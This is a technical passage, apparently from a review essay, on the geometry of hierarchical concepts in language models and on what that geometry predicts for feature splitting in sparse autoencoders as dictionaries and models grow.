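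$$\sum_i w_i\,p\cdot(c_i-p)\;=\;p\cdot\sum_i w_i c_i-\|p\|^2\;=\;0$$

The dot products between the parent and its offsets therefore average exactly zero in every layer, with or without whitening, whatever the model has learned. A distribution centred on zero is thus expected. Its width is more informative because it reflects how much individual children differ from the average.

The negative cosine between siblings' offsets has a similar explanation. Offsets from an average sum to zero, so they have to point in partly opposing directions. For *k* children with offsets of equal length, the mean cosine between two offsets is −1/(*k* − 1), so a value of −0.30 corresponds to a little over four children. Subtracting an average would produce this opposition in any set of vectors, although Shang and colleagues interpret it as how the model keeps siblings distinguishable.

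To see how far averaging alone can go, take four unrelated classes with orthogonal vectors of length 1 and call their average the parent:

| Pair of vectors | Measured | Four unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Offset and parent | about 0 | 0 |
| Offsets of two siblings | about −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Two siblings | positive, but below 0.72 | 0 |

The unrelated classes reproduce the two cosines that involve offsets, but not the similarity between siblings, which also raises the cosine between child and parent. The measurements therefore show that sibling concepts resemble one another inside language models, but they are much weaker evidence that the offset is at a right angle to the parent.

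Shang and colleagues compared their cosines with those for a random, unrelated concept, but they describe no control with shuffled members or with separate members for parent and child. As in the WordNet dispute, a comparison with a random concept cannot rule out set inclusion as the explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) has the same limitation. It finds a cosine near zero for real parents in image models and a significantly lower one for random pairs.

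A better test would use separate samples for parent and child, and compare the results with those obtained after shuffling members among the classes. The test on Gemma's unembedding vectors did both. An untrained network would be another useful baseline. The team already had such networks but used them to check its comparisons between models.

Those comparisons are better evidence that the differences between concepts are learned. After a single rotation to align two language models, the vectors between sibling concepts, such as the one from "cat" to "dog", point in nearly the same direction in both models, with a mean cosine of 0.91. The mean cosine is only 0.36 for the positions of the concepts themselves, and close to zero for differences in untrained networks. But two models can agree on the directions between siblings whatever angle those directions make with the parent.

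### Which coordinates the measurements use

The team used whitening because the model's own coordinates can be misleading. In one of their two-dimensional illustrations, the vectors contain no information about the second of two concepts. A formula that adds separate effects for the two concepts still explains 99.1% of the variance, because nearly all the variance lies along the first axis. After whitening, the same formula explains 56.4%.

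This is a good argument for whitening when studying which concepts a model represents. But an autoencoder minimises squared error in the original coordinates, where an axis with little variance contributes little to the loss. A distinction that looks prominent after whitening may therefore be too small to get a latent in a narrow dictionary.

This whitening also may not give the inner product that the theorem requires. Shang and colleagues whitened each model's activation vectors with their own covariance. Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors and adjusted the final states to match. The two procedures give the same angles between final states only if the states' covariance is proportional to the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance. The theory has no corresponding rule for layer 12.

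Park and colleagues found that the right angles between parents and offsets disappeared from Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening, which suggests that the choice of coordinates matters. For splitting, the most relevant test would be the equivalent comparison on activation vectors, with single tokens and the original coordinates.

### What a cosine of 0.72 implies about lengths

The measured cosine is still useful for judging whether the examples with equally long parents and offsets are realistic. If the offset is orthogonal to a parent of length 1, a cosine of 0.72 gives a child of length 1/0.72, or 1.39, and the offset's length is

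$$\sqrt{1.39^2-1}\approx 0.96$$

The typical offset is therefore almost as long as the parent, so the three-child example, in which both have length 1 and the cosine is 0.71, is realistic about their lengths. But its siblings are less alike than the measured ones. With offsets at a cosine of −0.30 instead of −0.5, two siblings would have a cosine of about 0.37 instead of 0.25.

The cosines of individual pairs could vary widely around the mean of 0.72. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.49, the mean would still be 0.72, but the offsets would be 0.33 times as long as their parents in the first half and 1.78 times as long in the second.

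### Words that move with their context

Averaging over many examples removes most of the effect of context, but an autoencoder has to reconstruct each token in its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how much context matters in 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five that asked the model to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, associated feelings or general knowledge. They recorded how far and in which direction each word's vector moved at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth.

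When the context changed, part of the shift was common to all words and part was specific to each. A typical shift pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average one (converting the paper's figures for spread into angles), and the leading principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the shifts. If every word had shifted by the same vector, the hierarchy would have been unaffected, because subtracting the parent from the child would cancel the shift.

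In the specific part of the shift, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. The similarities between shifts in one model also helped predict the shifts of held-out words in another.

The offset between a parent and child in an inner layer therefore depends on the sentence. The averages could be orthogonal even if the angle varied from token to token, and an average cosine would not show that variation. The result also limits how far the theory in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* can extend, because that theory gives each word one fixed vector. Hu and colleagues report that co-occurrence statistics cannot fully explain the similarity they found between models' inner representations.

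### Linear maps from child to parent

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Masaki Sakata, Benjamin Heinzerling and colleagues, studies inner layers in the model's own coordinates. It examines whether a linear map can turn a child concept's vector into its parent's.

From the text "Osaka is part of", the team takes the activation vector at the end of "Osaka" in one layer and the vector for "Japan" in a later layer. They estimate how the later vector responds to small changes in the earlier one, then average over eight examples to get a linear map for one domain and one level of the hierarchy. Inverting the map turns the vector for Japan into a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors of places. They assign a new place to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's vector.

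The experiments covered four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The best layers were towards the middle or later part of each model, such as layers 12 and 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 25 and 28 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. Training and test examples came from different branches, so a map fitted to Europe, the Americas and Oceania was tested on Asia and Africa. The experiments included only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

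The results for Llama 3.1 8B include interventions, in which the team subtracted the direction for the correct parent, added the direction for another and checked whether the model now preferred the other parent:

| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, average of children | Successful interventions, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
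| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The maps recover parents well in most domains, and the interventions show that the directions affect the model's output. In Qwen3 14B, however, the interventions for organisms had a success rate of only 0.12, even though the map's accuracy was about 0.8. The weak results for averages are another reason to be cautious about vectors built by averaging, although Sakata and colleagues did not whiten theirs.

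This evidence supports linearity, but not the claim that children's offsets are at right angles to their parent. For example, if a parent is (1, 0) and its two children are (1.5, 0.87) and (1.5, −0.87), the offsets are at 60 degrees to the parent. A linear map that divides the first coordinate by 1.5 and sets the second to zero still takes both children to the parent. This works only if the siblings share a component, and the angle of their offsets doesn't matter. The team's maps also run from one layer to another, so the angle between a child's vector in one layer and a parent's vector in the other has no clear meaning.

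The maps worked best when the team restricted them to about 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. This is consistent with Tree SAE's plots, in which the differences between siblings are low-dimensional. Those plots also could not show the angle to the parent.

A map trained on one domain often classified examples from another fairly well, but interventions transferred much worse, and for some pairs of domains they almost never succeeded. The model therefore does not seem to use the same directions for moving up a level in every hierarchy. The 2024 theorem does not predict shared directions, since "animal" and "Asia" each have their own vector and their own offsets.

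The team nevertheless found a similar overall shape in different domains, with parent directions clustered by branch and then arranged by depth. They compared the shapes using a measure from topology that tracks how clusters and loops form as one connects points at increasing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of that gap may come from processing, because the directions for the hierarchical domains had passed through a low-rank map and had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model.

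## What the geometry predicts for wider dictionaries and larger models

A wider dictionary uses more latents to represent the same activation vectors, so it cannot change any angle or offset inside the model. A larger model has different activation vectors and more dimensions. The geometry of parents and offsets has consequences for both wider dictionaries and larger models, but they need separate tests.

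The best-known increase in dictionary width is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If Sonnet had the same dimensions as GPT-3, the widest would have about 2,800 latents per dimension, according to the blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The widest dictionary in the first report of feature splitting had 256 latents per neuron.

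Combining the 2024 geometry with the L1 loss gives four predictions for dictionaries like these. They are derivations, not published results:

1. Families split roughly in order of their frequency times the squared length of their offsets, divided by the number of extra latents the split needs.
2. Split siblings keep a positive cosine with one another, and their average recovers the direction of the old parent latent.
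3. The differences between split siblings are orthogonal to the old parent latent.
4. Splitting continues down the tree, as each child becomes a parent in turn.

### Which families split first

Suppose that a parent has *k* equally common children whose offsets have length *b* and point as far apart as possible. Splitting the parent latent then removes a squared error of *b*² on every token of the family and requires *k* − 1 extra latents. Each extra latent removes the same share, however the dictionary groups the remaining children. In the three-child example the error falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. If the family makes up a fraction *f* of all tokens, each extra latent therefore lowers the average error by

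$$\frac{f\,b^2}{k-1}$$

A concept that has no latent yet competes for the same places, and its gain is its frequency times its own squared length. Four invented candidates show how the order can depart from plain frequency:

| Candidate | Share of tokens | Length of offset or concept | Children | Gain per extra latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.0025 |
| Family B | 0.5% | 1.5 | 3 | 0.0056 |
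| Family C | 1% | 1 | 11 | 0.0010 |
| Concept without a latent | 0.3% | 1 | – | 0.0030 |

Family B splits first, although it is the rarest of the three. The penalty slightly changes each family's gain, multiplying it by 1 − 2λ/(√(*a*² + *b*²) + *a*), where *a* is the parent's length. If some children are more common than others, the more common ones should get their own latents first.

The evidence so far concerns only frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, cite Templeton and colleagues' finding that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency. Their own simplest model gives the same result because it assigns all concepts the same length. A test of the geometry would measure offset lengths in the autoencoder's layer, without whitening, and check whether adding them to frequency better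 predicts the width at which a family splits than frequency alone.

Such a test would be only weakly sensitive to whether the offsets are at right angles to the parent. If every offset were at 60 degrees instead, the parent latent would capture part of it, and the error left for the children would still be three quarters of *b*².

### Where the split latents should point

For the same symmetrical family, the cosine between two siblings is

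$$\frac{a^2-b^2/(k-1)}{a^2+b^2}$$

The cosine between two siblings is positive as long as the offsets are shorter than √(*k* − 1) times the parent, where *k* is the number of children. For three children, the limit is 1.41 times the parent. The averages that Shang and colleagues measured imply a typical offset slightly shorter than the parent, so positive cosines are likely. They do not follow from the theorem, though, because the exact version of the 2024 theory makes siblings nearly orthogonal after whitening.

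A positive cosine would not be enough to identify siblings, either. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of latents that occur together also lie closer together than in a random arrangement. Latents for "bird" and "nest" could therefore be close without being siblings.

The average of the siblings is a better check, but it should be weighted by frequency. Suppose 60% of the animal tokens in the three-child example are mammals, 20% are birds and 20% are fish. With a small penalty, the best single column tilts about 35 degrees from the parent towards the mammal offset. The average of the three child columns has a cosine of 0.82 with this column when unweighted and 0.97 when weighted by frequency.

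The same tilt spoils the third prediction. The difference between mammal and bird is now at 60 degrees to the old latent, even though the model's own geometry is perfect. The difference between bird and fish is still at exactly 90 degrees, because those two are equally common. A fair test should use families whose children are equally common.

It should also multiply each column by its latent's typical activation. All columns have length 1, so a child with a long offset appears to contain less of the parent than it does. For example, suppose the parent has length 1 and two children have offsets of lengths 1 and 2, orthogonal to the parent and to each other. The difference between the children's unscaled columns has a cosine of 0.22 with the parent. After rescaling, the cosine is zero.

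Passing this test would be weak evidence of a meaningful hierarchy, because unrelated vectors of equal length also pass it, as the "bleggs" did. A clear failure in a balanced family would be more informative, because it would mean that the siblings contain different amounts of the parent's direction, which the theorem rules out.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They added latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error fell if a latent carried information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and rose if it duplicated something the narrow dictionary already represented.

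On GPT-2, the added latents mostly helped if their cosine with every column of the narrow dictionary was below about 0.7. A short calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose that the new latent reconstructs a vector *c* perfectly, and that the old latent's column has cosine *s* with *c*. The old latent alone leaves an error of ‖*c*‖²(1 − *s*²). With both active, the reconstruction contains the shared part twice, and the error is ‖*c*‖²*s*². The new latent therefore helps only if *s* is below 1/√2, or 0.71. (For Gemma Scope the team set the threshold at 0.4. Several old latents may share the overlap there; three orthogonal ones with cosines of 0.41 each would have the same effect as one at 0.71.)

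A child's cosine with its parent is also 0.71 when the offset is as long as the parent. Leask and colleagues' rule thus classes a child with a longer offset as novel, even if the narrow dictionary has a latent for its parent, so their counts of novel latents may include such children. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 latents of the wider dictionary had no close match in the narrower one. That leaves only 879 to represent what the old 768 did, so most of the added latents seem to represent new concepts rather than splits.

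Some of the 657 latents are probably entirely new. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrow dictionary have cosines of about 0.3. Others could be children with long offsets. It would be easy to check whether they fire mainly on tokens where one of the old broad latents fires. The chemical elements raise the same question at a much larger scale. Leask and colleagues recount that one of Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries had latents for particular elements that a smaller one did not represent. These latents could be new concepts or children of a broader latent for chemistry.

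Leask and colleagues also found wide latents that resembled several narrow ones at once, which a tree with one parent per child does not allow. To study these latents, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each column, and explained 55% of the variance. It split the column for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

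The parts resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, trained directly on activation vectors. This partly supports the second prediction, because directions from narrow dictionaries reappear as shared components of wide ones. But the parts of the Einstein latent do not lie on one path down a tree. Averaging its column with those of other scientists should recover "scientist", and averaging it with those of other Germans should recover "German". Each wide latent may belong to several families, and the predictions apply to each family separately.

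The 55% figure is not strong evidence for either picture, because in the three-child example the parent direction alone accounts for half of the squared length of each child's column. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs only the dictionary's columns, so it does not show whether the language model uses these parts.

### Further levels of the tree

Once "mammal" has its own latent, the formula for the gain applies again, with the frequency of mammals and the offsets of dogs, cats and whales. If every parent has three equally common children and all offsets are equally long, splitting one, two and three levels takes 3, 9 and 27 latents, and each tripling removes the same amount of error.

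In the GPT-2 dictionaries, by contrast, the gains shrink as the dictionary widens. Over the seven doublings from 768 to 98,304 latents, the error fell by 0.50, 0.33, 0.26, 0.17, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.07, while the number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44. Gains would shrink if offsets become shorter further down the tree, as the coarse-to-fine eigenvalues of the co-occurrence theory suggest. They would also shrink if the additional latents went to increasingly rare separate concepts, so the curve alone cannot confirm the fourth prediction.

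Comparisons of open dictionaries suggest the same thing, but they don't measure any angles. Shi and colleagues summarise SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved for all seven architectures, but absorption got worse for all except Matryoshka. We would expect both trends from the loss arithmetic, whatever the angle between parent and offset. The benchmark also evaluated each dictionary only once.

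### When splits stop matching concepts

The loss favors splitting latents even beyond the lowest level of a tree of concepts. Dorrell studied the case where the number of latents is unlimited. A single latent pointing straight at a data point always needs less total activation than two latents with different columns. In the limit, an optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray of data, which is a set of points in the same direction from the bias.

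Points within a distance λ of the bias need no latent, and points on the same ray need only one between them. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on a two-dimensional cross, only four became active, one for each arm. Real activation vectors can't share latents this way, because they vary with context and almost every token could have its own ray.

A stronger penalty does not prevent these splits. According to Dorrell, another latent can lower the loss whenever some token's residual is longer than λ. On any token with a single active latent, the penalty leaves a residual of length λ along that latent's column. If the residual also has any component at right angles to the column, its total length exceeds λ.

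Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Even the widest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had about 61,000 activation vectors per latent. But the pressure exists at every width, and it can cause splitting even when the data contain no finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, in which the data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with one latent per cloud.

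Late splits therefore need a separate check, such as training the same dictionary twice from different random starting points. Children that exist in the model should appear both times, while arbitrary divisions of a cloud should differ between runs. In a control experiment with 3,072 latents, Leask and colleagues found a close match in the second dictionary for 94% of the latents in the first. If dictionaries start making arbitrary splits as they get wider, this share should fall with width.

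### Continuous families as a rival explanation

Some properties vary continuously or in a cycle and have no natural child concepts. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models. Michaud and colleagues call such a structure a feature manifold and asked how many latents it can take up. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that as they added latents, each covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly. Someone reading the latents' top examples would see what looks like one broad latent splitting into specific ones.

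Their worry was that common manifolds could use up a dictionary's width. In their model, the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept is proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a concept with *n* latents is proportional to *n* to the power −β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of width *N* discovers grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

When α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, making a dictionary ten times as wide yields only five times as many discovered concepts. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million concepts. A deep tree could similarly take up latents that would otherwise represent rare concepts, because its error falls only with the logarithm of the number of latents.

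Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. They sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and the manifolds harmless. They also acknowledge that firing frequencies may not reflect the frequencies of the underlying concepts.

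The strongest evidence against the worry comes from manifolds whose points also vary in intensity. When the team placed points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension. Dorrell's argument implies that an ideal dictionary would keep improving, so the one-step encoder is probably the limitation. A flat boundary that cuts off a narrow arc of a small circle cuts off a much wider arc of a larger one. This problem doesn't arise for siblings at the corners of a simplex, because a boundary through the origin can separate one from the others at any intensity.

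A tree and a manifold should also differ in how close neighbouring latents become. The table compares latents spaced evenly around a circle with the lowest level of a tree in which every parent has three children and all lengths are 1:

| Latents on the circle | Cosine of neighbours | Latents in the tree | Cosine of siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 27 | 0.63 |

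In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with extremely close neighbours. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, the neighbour in each such pair never fired. This is evidence against latents finely dividing circles, but not against them dividing higher-dimensional manifolds, which have room for many latents at moderate cosine similarities.

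The pattern of similarities between latents can also help distinguish a tree from a circle. Siblings in a tree form blocks, in which all members are about equally close to one another and equally far from their cousins. On a circle, similarity falls off gradually on both sides of each latent. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues, working with Llama-3.1-8B, found latents covering manifolds redundantly, with far more latents than the manifolds have dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. The decades could be parents of single years, but each final digit recurs in every decade, so a single tree cannot account for both.

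### More dimensions in the model

The geometry needs surprisingly little room. According to *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, a tree with *L* levels below the root and *b* children per parent needs a dimension *d* of at least

$$d \ge L+b-1$$

if all offsets are orthogonal to their parents and all siblings form regular simplices. Each level above the lowest siblings adds one orthogonality condition, and the siblings themselves need *b* − 1 dimensions. The three-child example has one level and needs three dimensions, which is exactly what it uses. With WordNet's 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent, the bound is 38. CLIP, the image model in that paper, has 768 dimensions and Gemma-2B has 2,048, so the bound does not explain why a larger model would represent hierarchies differently.

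The bound is low because it counts the dimensions along only one path down the hierarchy. Different branches may reuse the same dimensions, so the axis from fish to bird could also be the axis from tree to flower. Such reuse satisfies both conditions in the bound, but it conflicts with the 2024 definition of a concept vector because adding the bird offset to a final state would also favour flowers over trees.

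If no two branches share a dimension, the tree needs as many dimensions as it has concepts at the lowest level. With seven levels and three children per parent, that is 2,187 dimensions, which is more than Gemma-2B has, while the bound requires only 9. Real models presumably lie in between, with directions that overlap slightly. A model with four times as many dimensions can halve the typical overlap.

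The co-occurrence theory in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* gives a more specific prediction, because word vectors with fewer dimensions lose the finest splits first. The seven-word organism tree shows what this does to the angles:

| Dimensions kept | Cosine of *organism* and *animal* − *organism* | Cosine of *animal* and *bird* − *animal* | Length of *bird* − *animal* |
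|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.86 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.96 |
| 7 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 1.05 |

With two dimensions, plants and animals already have separate vectors, and the offset from "organism" to "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the "organism" vector. Bird and fish still share the same vector, and the short offset from "animal" to "bird" points almost straight back towards the origin. This offset becomes orthogonal to the "animal" vector only when the vectors have a dimension for the difference between bird and fish.

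Going from two to four dimensions makes the squared length of the bird offset about 64 times as large, and the gain from splitting "animal" grows by a similar factor. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the effect should concern much finer distinctions. Larger models should have longer offsets far down the tree, with angles closer to 90 degrees, while broad categories change little. At equal width, a dictionary for a larger model may therefore contain finer splits, unless other new concepts take up the latents those splits would need.

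The existing measurements do not isolate the effect of model size. Nava and Wyart used only Gemma-2B, and Park and colleagues compared Gemma-2B with Llama-3-8B, which has a different vocabulary and different training data. A cleaner test would use a family such as Pythia, whose models of different sizes were trained on the same text. It would measure the angles and offset lengths at each level of WordNet for each model size, with the same controls used for Gemma's unembedding vectors (separate samples and shuffled words).

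Such a test could also help decide between the two accounts of the geometry. If departures from 90 degrees are only interference between overlapping directions, they should shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. If the co-occurrence theory is right, a systematic part of them should remain even in the largest model.
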